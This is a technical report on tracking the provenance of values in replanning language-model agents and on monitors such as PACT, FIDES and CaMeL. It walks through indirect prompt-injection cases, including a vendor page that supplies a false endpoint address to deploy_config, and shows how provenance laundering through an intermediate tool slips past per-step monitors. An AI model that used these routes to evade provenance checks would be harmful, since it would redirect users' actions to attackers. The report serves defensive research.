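# Tracking where values come from when language model agents replan

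## What do provenance and replanning mean in a language model agent?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary functions that search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or change a setting. Most tools need values, such as a recipient, a file path or a server address, and the agent often takes these from something it has read. Provenance tracking means recording where each value came from, so that a check just before a tool runs can take that history into account. This matters for security because an agent reads text written by strangers and then acts with its user's permissions.

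### The agent loop

A run starts with a user's request, which the model turns into a plan. The plan may be a full list of steps or just a choice of what to do next. The model then issues a tool call, a request to run a named function with a value for each of its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and calls the model again. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each a triple ⟨tool, arguments, result⟩. The agent's context at a given step consists of all earlier inputs, outputs and written reasoning by the model, joined end to end.

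Many agents choose each step from this whole context, including whatever the last tool returned. Replanning means choosing or revising the remaining steps in this way after seeing the results of earlier ones. Alternatively, the model can write the complete plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else, and the agent then carries out that plan unchanged. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) call this alternative plan-execution isolation and give CaMeL, a published defence, as an example. They argue that realistic tasks often need replanning.

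One sample task is to summarise the latest email from Alice and draft a reply. The plan has three steps: fetch the email into a variable, summarise that variable, and draft a reply from the summary. Nothing in Alice's email can add a fourth step, because the plan is fixed before the agent opens the email. Her words can still shape the reply, because the results of one step become the arguments of the next. A fixed plan therefore determines which tools run and in what order, but some values are unknown until the tools return them.

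### An example

In an invented example that later sections also use, a user asks an agent to update a billing service's endpoint setting, which is the network address other programs use to reach the service. The user asks the agent to take the current address from the company inventory.

1. The agent looks up the service in the inventory. The lookup times out.
2. The agent replans. It looks for another place that might list the address and reads a vendor's web page.
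3. It passes the page to a field-extraction tool, which returns one short string, an address.
4. It calls `deploy_config` with the name of the service and that address.

If the inventory had responded, the run would have had two steps, the lookup and the call to `deploy_config`. In both runs, the final call uses the same function and argument names, with a well-formed address in the expected place, so a reviewer who saw only that call could not tell which run had produced it. But replanning changed the source of the address, which is now decided by whoever can edit the vendor's page instead of the people who maintain the inventory. The user's request never changed, and each of the agent's steps looks reasonable by itself.

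The extraction tool makes the change harder to notice because the address now comes from a tool inside the company instead of the web. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested cases like this, in which a value from the web passes through an intermediate tool before reaching a protected call such as `deploy_config`. An agent with a fixed plan would have stopped at the time-out, leaving the old setting intact and the task undone.

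### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to steer an agent by placing text in content it will read, which requires no access to the agent itself. Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages, send emails or insert entries into a shared database, but cannot tamper with the agent's instructions, the model's weights or the machine on which the agent runs.

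Fan and colleagues describe the attack in terms of replanning. The attacker succeeds when untrusted content changes the next plan enough to determine an authority-bearing argument, meaning one that decides where an action goes or what it executes. In their illustration, a user asks the agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email, but if it also determines the recipient, the attacker can use the user's mailbox. In the running example, the attacker doesn't even need a hidden command. The agent went to the vendor's page looking for an address, so a false address in an ordinary table would be enough.

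Developers wrap each part of the context in role tags, which mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, so that the model can keep track of who wrote what. But the model receives all of this as one stream of text, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, present evidence that the tags have little influence inside the model. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect.

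They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under its correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in the user's tags, the same text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as the user's, so its style outweighed its tags. These figures come from a single conversation, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models. They also measured this confusion in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% of the time where it found the most. This is only a correlation, but it is steep enough to give good reason not to rely on the model to identify who is speaking.

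The software around the model can identify where text came from better than the model can, because it runs every tool and inserts every result. When it inserts a piece of text, it has exact information about the source. Provenance tracking tries to preserve that information outside the model.

### The basic terms

A source is a place where data enters the agent. In the example, the sources are the user's message, the inventory and the vendor's page. A sink is a tool call through which data can cause harm, here `deploy_config`. Cai and colleagues call a tool a source if its return value may contain an attacker's content, and a sink if running it may affect security. In this report, sources also include trusted origins, because a check on an address has to recognise good origins as well as bad ones.

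The provenance of a value is the record of which sources contributed to it and which steps it passed through. Its origin set contains all of those sources. If the agent builds a value from the user's message and a web page, both belong to the set, even if the page contributed very little. The trust level of a value is a rank that reflects who could have controlled it. Fan and colleagues use four ranks, which from highest to lowest are the agent framework's own constants, the user's words, tool outputs, and external content such as web pages and emails. The rank does not measure whether the value is true, since an inventory entry may be out of date even though it ranks above a vendor's page that is correct. A label is provenance information that software attaches to a single value or to the whole context.

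Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. Cai and colleagues say a source has this implicit influence if replacing what it returned with neutral content changes the agent's call or its arguments. The time-out in the example has implicit influence because, although no part of the error message reaches `deploy_config`, the error led the agent to take the address from the web instead of the inventory. A model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a change after one replay is evidence of influence but not proof.

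Influence is also different from justification. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the record of what shaped an outcome from the record of what supports it, and points out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A complete history of the billing address would show that it came from the vendor's page, but not whether the page is correct.

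### Information flow in ordinary programs

Most of these ideas are far older than language models. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave them a mathematical form. Her model has five parts:

- a set of objects that hold information, such as files or variables;
- a set of processes that move information between them;
- a set of security classes, one of which belongs to each object;
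- an operator ⊕ that combines classes;
- a relation → that states which class may flow into which.

Under the model, a program may compute a value from objects a₁, …, aₙ and store it in b only if A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B, where A₁, …, Aₙ and B are the objects' classes. A system is secure when no sequence of operations can cause a flow that violates the relation →. Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, and that ⊕ gives that bound. In one of her examples, the classes are combinations of medical, financial and criminal records. Information derived from both a medical and a financial file may flow only to an object whose class includes both kinds of record.

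Her examples are about keeping secret information from leaking. With an agent, the danger is often that a stranger's data ends up where it can direct an action. The same model covers this case because its mathematics does not depend on what the classes stand for. One can order the classes by trust and let information flow from more trusted classes to less trusted ones, but not the other way.

Denning and Denning (1977) note in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that information flow is transitive. If a program computes z from x, and then y from z, information has passed from x to y, even though x does not appear in the last statement. The extracted address depends on the vendor's page in the same way. Anyone who looks only at the last step will name the extraction tool as the address's origin and miss the page.

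Denning also separated explicit from implicit flow, using statements such as `if a = 0 then b := c`. When a is zero, the program copies c into b, which is an explicit flow from c to b. Information also flows implicitly from a to b in every case, because even an unchanged b reveals something about a. She credits J. S. Fenton's abstract "Data Mark Machine" with a way to handle implicit flows at run time. The machine keeps a security class for the program's current position. It combines that class with the condition's class when the program enters a branch, so that everything the program writes there inherits the combined class. It restores the old class when the program leaves the branch.

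Taint tracking applies the same idea to running programs. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley reduce it to three sets of rules, for introducing taint, propagating it and checking it. Their smallest example is a three-line program that reads a number from outside and doubles it to get x, adds 5 to that to get y, and then jumps to the instruction at address y. The input carries a mark, x inherits the mark from the input and y inherits it from x, and the check before the jump halts the program. In the simplest version, the mark is a single bit. Schwartz and colleagues note that it can instead record the particular source, which makes it similar to an origin set. They also name two kinds of error. Overtainting is marking a value that does not derive from a tainted source, and undertainting is missing a flow that occurred.

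Newsome and Song's TaintCheck, described in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, applied this approach to internet worms. It marked data arriving from the network, followed the marks through every copy and arithmetic operation, and raised an alarm when the program was about to use marked data in an unsafe way, for example as a jump address. Because the check happened at the moment of use, it worked regardless of the route the data had taken. The unoptimised prototype made programs between 1.5 and 40 times slower, but in its default configuration it gave no false alarms on the programs tested. Newsome and Song chose not to track implicit influence. Arithmetic also sets the processor's condition flags, which decide later branches, but TaintCheck ignored those flags because "it is normal for untrusted data to influence them".

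### Why paraphrase breaks taint tracking

Taint tracking relies on each machine instruction having a short list of operands, which determines how marks pass from input to output. A call to a language model has in effect one operand, the whole context, and any part of it may have shaped any word of the output. If a tracker marks the output whenever any of the input is marked, everything the model writes after reading its first web page is tainted, including an address it copied faithfully from the user's message. This overtainting makes the marks useless for telling one argument from another.

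Searching the output for pieces of the source text can miss information that came from the source, because models routinely summarise, translate and reword. In a test scenario that Cai and colleagues built, a research agent reads a web page that contains a confidential note about a patient, then restates the substance of the note in its final memo, leaving no exact substring for a tracker to find. By their account, FIDES, an existing defence, instead uses the labels of sources and sinks and known paths between tools. It flags the memo because a page-reading tool fed a report-writing tool, but it would flag a legitimate research task for the same reason.

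Rewording is less of a problem for addresses, paths and commands than for prose, because a reworded address usually no longer works, so the model is more likely to copy it exactly. Literal matching is therefore still somewhat useful for the arguments where a mistake does the most harm. It can still fail, because a model can also assemble an address from parts it read in different places.

Implicit influence is even harder to track. In a program, a tool can find the branch in the code and identify where it ends. In an agent, the corresponding choice happens inside the model's weights, as Cai and colleagues stress, and may leave no text at the sink to compare. An agent also has no equivalent of the point where Fenton's machine restores the old class. A web page can affect every later choice while it remains in the context.

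## How is a value's origin carried from step to step, and what goes wrong when it is not?

Software can keep a separate provenance label for each value, or one label for everything the model has read. With separate labels, a web page affects only the labels of values that came from it, so an agent that has read the page can still use an address from the company inventory. But the software has to compute a new label whenever a tool or a model makes a new value from old ones. If it records only the latest step, a stranger's data can pass through an internal tool and come out with that tool's trust level.

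### A label on every value

Fan and colleagues built a monitor, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), that keeps a label for every value in a run. The label of a value v is π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩, where

- O(v) is the origin set;
- τ(v) is the trust level, one of the four ranks TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL;
- B(v) is the set of unresolved obligations, which are conditions that v must still meet before the agent can use it. A company might require the user to confirm any new address, for example, and this obligation would stay on the address until the user did so.

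A value gets its first label when it enters the agent. Each tool's output specification sets the label for what the tool returns. By default, only structured results from internal tools start at TOOL_OUTPUT, while web pages, emails, retrieved files and replies from outside services start at EXTERNAL.

When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their labels:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

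When an agent combines two values, the result keeps the origins and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels. If an agent joins a host name that the user typed to a path from a web page, the result has the origins {user, `web_fetch`} and the trust level EXTERNAL. Denning's operator ⊕ did the same for security classes. Unions and minimums give the same result in any order, so the order in which the agent combines values does not affect the label. A merge cannot remove an origin or raise trust. PACT can raise trust only through endorsement, a deliberate step after a defined check, and even then the original origins stay on the label.

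A value computed from several sources should carry the union of their origins, because any of them could have shaped it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, uses sets of people in the same way. If A, B and C can write one document and B, C and D can write another, any of the four could have contributed to a text that joins the two. Secrecy requires the intersection instead. If the same two groups are the permitted readers of the documents, only B and C may read the joined text, because only they may read both.

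The origin set and the trust level overlap, but each can catch something the other misses. A trust level of TOOL_OUTPUT does not distinguish the inventory from a tool that extracts text from web pages. The origin set distinguishes them, but a rule about origins works only for sources that someone thought to list.

### The same address with and without its history

Suppose the company in the running example sets two conditions on the address in `deploy_config`. Its trust level must be at least TOOL_OUTPUT, which lets the agent use addresses from the inventory, as the user asked. Its origin set must not contain `web_fetch`, the tool that reads web pages.

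If the inventory responds, the address has the label ⟨{`inventory`}, TOOL_OUTPUT, ∅⟩ and meets both conditions. If the lookup times out, the agent fetches the vendor's page, whose label is ⟨{`web_fetch`}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩, and passes it to the extraction tool. A per-step monitor labels the result by the last tool alone, as ⟨{`extract`}, TOOL_OUTPUT, ∅⟩. This label also meets both conditions, so the monitor allows the call, and the billing service's traffic goes to whatever address the page's editor chose. A monitor that accumulates origins records {`web_fetch`, `extract`} instead and blocks the call because the set includes `web_fetch`.

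| Where the address came from | Origins recorded | Sink that accepts tool output but forbids `web_fetch` | Sink that requires USER trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | `inventory` | Call allowed | Call blocked |
| Vendor's page, latest step only | `extract` | Call allowed | Call blocked |
| Vendor's page, all steps | `web_fetch`, `extract` | Call blocked | Call blocked |

The mistake in the second row is provenance laundering, in which untrusted data passes through an intermediate step and then appears to have a more trusted origin. The extraction tool did exactly what the agent asked, so the attacker did not need to control it or find a fault in it.

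The last column shows PACT's default for destinations such as recipients, URLs and paths, which normally require USER trust or higher. Tool output ranks below that, so the monitor would block both the inventory's address and the vendor's, with or without the history. Laundering therefore works only if the sink accepts tool output. But companies have a good reason to create such sinks. In the example, the user did not know the address and told the agent to look it up.

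Fan and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the trust level of the extracted address. Their merge rule would give it the lower of EXTERNAL and TOOL_OUTPUT, which is EXTERNAL, and the call would fail on trust alone. But in an appendix they write that a web-derived value may have TOOL_OUTPUT trust after an intermediate tool has summarised or reformatted it, probably because PACT labels a tool's result by that tool's output specification, whatever went into the tool. If so, only the origin set protects against laundering, and the call in the example fails only because somebody listed `web_fetch` as forbidden. If the same false address had arrived by email, through a mail-reading tool that nobody had listed, the monitor would have allowed the call.

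Output specifications are a weak point more generally. Fan and colleagues tested four kinds of mistake in the rules for tools and found that other safeguards at least partly made up for three of them. The exception was an output specification that assigned too much trust to a tool's results.

Two other designs avoid the problem by including a tool's inputs in the label of its output. In Costa and colleagues' system, the label of a result combines the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. The defence in *SPA* (2026), designed for agents that keep data between queries, combines the label of the inputs with the label that the tool assigns to its own output. It applies the same rule to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but cannot call tools, so whatever that model writes is no more trusted than what it read. A drawback is that even when a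 tool checks its input, for instance by comparing an address with an approved list, its output is no more trusted than that input unless the designers add an explicit endorsement.

SPA also tracks some of the implicit influence that the time-out had in the example. It keeps a label for the current position in the plan, much as Fenton's machine did, and adds that label to everything that happens inside a branch or loop. If a plan contained the instruction to use the vendor's page when the lookup fails, each step under that condition would inherit the label of the lookup's result. SPA can do this because it checks a written plan, which shows where each branch ends.

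A monitor that looks only for matching text can also get a value's history wrong. If the vendor's address happened to appear in an old inventory entry for another service, a search would name the inventory as the source, even though the agent took the address from the web page. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes AuthorityFlow, a monitor that works backwards from a pending call to the facts from which each argument follows. For each fact, it finds evidence in the task or in a tool's output and keeps the exact stretch of source text. It keeps the intermediate facts as well as the final value, so a coincidental match does not justify an argument. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents record the material for this kind of reconstruction as they run. The record would link the tool selected, its schema, the argument values, the result and whatever later used the result in a single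 chain.

### How much the accumulated origins matter

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of cross-step origins by switching them off in a controlled comparison. With the full monitor, the agent completed every legitimate task (100% utility) and every attack failed (100% security). Without cross-step origins, utility stayed at 100% but security fell to 80%. They attribute the loss to untrusted content that appeared trusted after passing through intermediate tool calls. When they kept the origins but removed the separate rules for different kinds of argument, security stayed at 100% but utility fell to 40%.

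Removing the origins did not change utility. Recording more origins can only lead a monitor to block more calls, so at best it leaves utility unchanged. It did so in this comparison because none of the legitimate tasks needed a value to travel from a forbidden source through a tool to a protected call. A company whose vendors publish their current addresses only on the web would have such tasks, and recording origins would block them.

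The size of the security effect is uncertain because Fan and colleagues do not say how many attacks they used in the comparison. Their main set had eight scenarios, and no whole number of successes out of eight gives 80%, so the comparison must have used a different set. A single missed attack out of five would produce the 80%. The comparison shows that some attacks succeed only when a monitor does not retain earlier steps, but the 20% is not an estimate of how common those attacks are.

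They also ran 75 tests of agents that replan, with runs of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and no attack succeeded. These were again controlled scenarios in which the monitor received the correct labels. The length of a run should then make no difference, because a union keeps every member of the sets it combines, so the tests mainly confirm that the program follows the rule. Length would matter much more if the software had to infer each label. For example, if it had a 99% chance of preserving an origin at each step, the origin would survive 5 steps 95% of the time and 20 steps only 82% of the time.

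### Deciding without knowing the next step

PACT decides whether to allow each call before the agent's later calls are known. Fan and colleagues prove a property called prefix-based soundness, which makes this safe. Suppose an agent has made the calls c₁, …, cₖ₋₁ and now proposes cₖ. If PACT allows cₖ given the labels that the earlier calls produced, the conditions it checked for cₖ hold whatever calls cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ follow.

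In the proof, the monitor's decision depends on the values' labels at the time of the check, the proposed call and the rules for the tool. Later steps can produce new values with more origins or less trust, but they cannot change any of these three inputs.

This suits an agent that replans, because its later steps may not exist yet when the monitor has to decide. When the agent in the example looked up the service in the inventory, it had no plan to read a vendor's page. The monitor could allow the lookup without considering whether the agent would later read one, then judge the call to `deploy_config` by the labels accumulated by then. SPA, by contrast, needs a plan to verify.

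However, the theorem assumes that the labels and rules are correct, which is the hard part in practice. It also covers each call separately, so it does not rule out a series of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. And because future steps cannot affect a decision, they cannot correct it either. If the company discovers an hour later that someone had tampered with the inventory, the labels will show which calls used it, but those calls will already have run.

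### Laundering through a trusted intermediary

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) provides a second measurement of laundering, from research on agent memory. Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a fact as a set of possible values with a probability for each, and every new observation shifts those probabilities. Each observation has a reliability r between 0 and 1, which is the lower of two scores, one for the channel it came through and one for how confident its wording sounds. Confident wording therefore cannot raise r above the channel's score.

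The limit works because of how Nous updates its probabilities. When there are two possible values, an observation multiplies the odds of the value it reports by r/(1 − r), where r is the channel's score. For a score of 0.2 this factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false claim lowers its odds. In Singh's simulation, four trusted observations established the true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through such a channel. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials at each setting, but it always succeeded against a memory that kept only the latest value. The protection holds for scores up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55, because repetition then raises the false value's odds.

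Singh next sent the same false claims through a tool the agent trusted, which had taken in the attacker's data. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the claims received the tool's score, and the success rate returned to 0% when they kept their original source's score. The same thing happened in a small coding assistant working on a single repository, where the false claim was that the project had switched databases.

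The results are this clean partly because little in the experiment could vary. The data were synthetic, and an oracle gave every channel the right score, so the system never had to work out which channels to trust. Singh describes the tracking that would carry a low score through a trusted tool but does not implement it. The 0% result therefore shows what correct labels would achieve, but not whether software can produce them. The 100% result is more informative because it shows that the defence, which had withstood 50 false claims in a row, failed completely once the claims had the wrong label.

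Singh also measured how much the cap on reliability lowers accuracy when the less trusted source is right. With true corrections from a channel that scored 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. Provenance labels have the same drawback, since the monitor in the billing example would block the vendor's address even if it were correct.

An agent can act as its own intermediary. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can rewrite a stranger's text into a stored memory that later looks like part of the user's history.

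### One label for everything the model has read

The coarsest way to track origins is to give the whole context a single label, which can only become less trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a basic agent that combines the label of each new message with the label of the conversation so far. The combined label applies to whatever the model writes next and to any tool call it requests, including all of the arguments. The software treats every argument as if the whole context influenced it, so it doesn't have to work out which parts actually did.

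This makes laundering through a tool much harder, because the extracted address joins a context that the vendor's page has already made EXTERNAL. A whole-context label also covers implicit influence that PACT's labels miss. Suppose the vendor's page leads the agent to look up the wrong service in the inventory. The resulting address comes entirely from the inventory, so its individual label shows no untrusted source. A whole-context label still marks the address as untrusted, because the model chose the lookup after reading the page.

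But labeling the whole context causes overtainting, which can block legitimate calls at every later step. Suppose the inventory comes back just after the agent has read the vendor's page. The agent ignores the page, takes the right address from the inventory and calls `deploy_config`. With a label on each value, the address has the origin set {`inventory`} and the monitor allows the call. With a whole-context label, the monitor blocks this call and every later one that requires more than EXTERNAL trust. Costa and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" of the basic agent. In one of their examples, a user asks for the top three emails as a Slack message. The user's request determines which tools to run and who should receive the message, but a rule that sensitive calls must come from a trusted context still blocks the message because the agent has read the emails. FIDES reduces the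 problem by keeping untrusted results out of the context until the agent needs them.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its trust level. Combining (R, t) with the label (R′, t′) of a new result gives (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). After any number of results, the label is the starting label combined with the label of every result, so the software needs to store only one running pair. The paper also proves that if a call fails because trust is too low, or because a recipient may not see the data, no further reading can make it succeed. This is a particular problem for an agent that replans, because looking for a better source is often a sensible response to a bad one, but here even a perfect source leaves the label unchanged.

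APPA's remedy is to have the agent read the risky web page in a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that inherits the current label. The branch can return only data in a form that the agent fixed beforehand, such as a number within set limits or a choice from a closed list, and the software then discards the rest. A manipulated branch can still pick a false answer from the list, so the returned value remains untrusted unless whoever configures the system decides to trust it.

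Kravchenko and colleagues tested their system with and without such child branches on 20 simulated corporate workflows. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the runs, compared with 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded in either case. The exact difference may not carry over to other work, because the runs repeat the same 20 designs and they devised both the defence and the workflows. The corresponding author is also at Archestra, a vendor. Still, the improvement fits their proof, since the extra completions came from letting the agent read things without lowering its main label.

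### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

One version of the whole-context approach has a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a monitor with a "fence". At the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol notes that this is the FIDES rule for consequential actions with the whole context as the label.

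The proof's definition of security must allow deliberate disclosures, such as a calendar assistant's reply to a meeting request. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more about the secrets from it than from the reference agent. In one example, an agent reads a private account number, then an email, and writes a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, so an instruction injected into the email could make it request a web address that contains the number. This counts as a leak because the reference agent would never make that request. A fence removes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, so the injected request fails.

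Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan secure in this sense, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction, under these conditions:

- Each injection produces a single call, to one of the tools that the fence withdraws.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- No trusted input restores a withdrawn tool.
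- The attacker can see the content and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run is finite. For runs that may go on for ever, the model must also be unable to obey injections for ever.

To prevent leaks by giving up its sending tool, an agent has to do so no later than its first read of untrusted content. If it reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up the tool, an injected call can send the secret out before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool between the email and the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. A similar problem arises when an agent handles one request after another and needs its tools back each time. If the monitor restores them while the previous email is still in the context, the model can later follow instructions in that email. The monitor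 can safely restore the tools only in a fresh session that clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.

A fence also stops legitimate work. An agent that has to reply after reading an email cannot do so if the fence withdraws its sending tool. Dongol's definition does not count this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. Under this definition, a monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure, so developers have to measure utility separately.

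The theorem also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, because otherwise there is no reference agent to compare with. Dongol therefore excludes agents whose model chooses every call, including those that replan freely from what they have read. The billing example falls outside the theorem for another reason too, since the attacker there wants to change a setting and the proof covers only leaks.

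## What may a value of known origin decide in a tool call?

A correct label shows where a value came from, but a monitor also needs a rule about what a value from that source may be used for. In the earlier example, where the agent summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss, the page may supply the message body but not the recipient. A body and a recipient taken from the page can have identical labels, so the rule has to depend on which argument each one fills.

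### Argument roles

PACT (Fan et al.) assigns each tool argument one of six roles. Each role has a default minimum trust level on the scale TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL.

| Role | What the argument decides | Examples | Lowest trust accepted by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Where the action goes | Recipient, URL, file path, bank account | USER |
| Command | What the tool executes | Shell command, query that changes data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
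| Credential | Which secret grants access | Password, API key | TRUSTED |
| Content | What the action carries | Message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Which object the tool picks out | Record ID, filter | Set for each tool |
| Control | How the tool behaves | Overwrite flag, trial-run flag | A conservative default |

The default for credentials is strict enough to refuse even a password that the user has typed.

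A role belongs to an argument of a particular tool, because arguments with the same name can mean different things in different tools. A `query` is content when sent to a search engine but a command when sent to a tool that changes a database. Software can infer roles from a tool's description, though it makes mistakes.

### Contracts and the three checks

The rules for a tool form its contract, which has a precision level, an output specification and one entry for each argument. An entry has the form

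a = (name, role, τₘᵢₙ, F, R, D), where

- τₘᵢₙ is the lowest trust level that the argument accepts;
- F is the set of forbidden origins;
- R is the set of obligations that any value must meet to fill this argument, such as confirmation by the user;
- D is the set of trusted procedures that may clear a failed check.

Just before the tool runs, PACT takes each value v, with its label ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩, and checks three conditions:

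1. τ(v) ≥ τₘᵢₙ, so the value is trusted enough;
2. O(v) ∩ F = ∅, so none of its origins is forbidden;
3. B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged, so the agent has met every obligation that came with the value or that the argument imposes.

If any argument fails a check, PACT blocks the whole call, unless a procedure in D clears the failure. In the email example, the boss's address has the label ⟨{`user`}, USER, ∅⟩ and passes as a target. The summary has the label ⟨{`web_fetch`}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ and passes as content. An address from the page would have the same label as the summary but would fail the first check if used as a target.

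The checks do not examine the text, so rewording an injected instruction does not help the attacker. For the same reason, PACT does not protect against a harmful message that arrives in the body of a permitted email.

### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor without roles cannot handle the email example. They define a flat monitor as one that gives each tool a single label, High or Low. It blocks a call when the tool is High and any argument has less trust than a fixed threshold. The proof compares two runs that both end in `send_email(recipient, body)`:

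- W₁: the recipient comes from the user and the body from `web_fetch`;
- A₁: the recipient and the body both come from `web_fetch`.

W₁ is the email the user wanted, and A₁ is the one an attacker has redirected. The least trusted argument in each is EXTERNAL, so a monitor that applies one rule to every call containing EXTERNAL data either blocks both emails, including the legitimate one, or allows both, including the attacker's. PACT requires USER trust for the recipient and accepts EXTERNAL for the body, so it allows W₁ and blocks A₁.

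The theorem states only that cases like this exist, and one pair of emails is enough to prove it. It does not rule out every monitor that gives one answer for the whole call. PACT also gives one answer, since a single failed argument stops the whole call. The flat monitor fails because it uses only the lowest trust level among the arguments. A monitor that ignored the body and required a trusted recipient would also give one answer, and it would handle both emails correctly. Whether the theorem applies to an existing defence therefore depends on what information the defence's rules use.

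### The 17-scenario comparison

Fan and colleagues compared PACT with no defence and with their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL. The 17 scenarios covered email, messaging, files, code execution, API calls and calendars. Every defence received correct labels, so the comparison tests only the rules.

| Defence | Legitimate calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
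| FIDES, reimplemented | 6 of 9 (66.7%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| PACT with argument roles | 9 of 9 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The counts follow from the errors that Fan and colleagues report. They also write that each scenario contains both a legitimate action and an attack, which would make 17 of each, but the percentages fit only nine legitimate actions and eight attacks. With only nine legitimate calls, each one accounts for 11 percentage points.

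Another experiment varied the precision of PACT's contracts. At L0, the monitor blocks a call if any argument ranks below TRUSTED, as even a value typed by the user does. L1 applies one threshold to all arguments of the same kind of tool. L2 checks each argument by its role, and L3 adds procedures that can clear a failed check. No attack succeeded at any level, while the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. A second theorem explains the direction of this change by showing that each level blocks only calls that the previous level would also block.

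The size of the steps is less certain. The figures 8.3% and 58.3% correspond to 1 and 7 out of 12, so they cannot come from the nine legitimate cases in the main comparison. In the previous section's test that removed roles, the same L1 rule completed only 40%. The benefit of roles evidently depends on how many tasks in a set mix trusted and untrusted arguments.

PACT's perfect score is also unsurprising, because Fan and colleagues designed the scenarios to test the distinction that PACT's contracts make, and they supplied the labels. The scores of FIDES and CaMeL are more informative if the reimplementations follow the same rules as the originals.

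### Do CaMeL and FIDES already check single arguments?

Fan and colleagues write that FIDES and CaMeL both treat a tool call as a single unit, and so cannot treat a recipient differently from a message body. They say they reimplemented both to compare enforcement rules, without reproducing the full systems. But other accounts of CaMeL describe rules that check individual arguments. Xiang and colleagues print a simplified CaMeL policy for calendar events that checks only the attendees and allows the call if they are trusted. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar rule for email, under which CaMeL sends the message if the recipient is a known, trusted address and can otherwise ask the user to approve it.

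This email rule allows W₁ and blocks A₁, so the separation theorem does not apply to CaMeL with such a rule. CaMeL can still block a legitimate email to protect secrecy. Its rule for money transfers, as Xiang and colleagues paraphrase it, requires the recipient to come only from the user and to have permission to see every other argument. A similar permission requirement for email would block sending a summary of a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read the document.

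In FIDES, the answer depends on the rule. Costa and colleagues' general rule for consequential actions requires the choice of tool and all the arguments to be trusted. This rule is a flat monitor, and it blocks W₁. Their rule for a messaging tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and it gets both emails right.

In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a third rule for sending email and money. It allows a call if the model chose the tool in a trusted context, whatever the arguments' labels. FIDES can keep a web page's text out of that context, so W₁ passes. The call would also pass if the agent's plan were to take the recipient from the page. FIDES can therefore express the right rule, but its published results come from a looser one.

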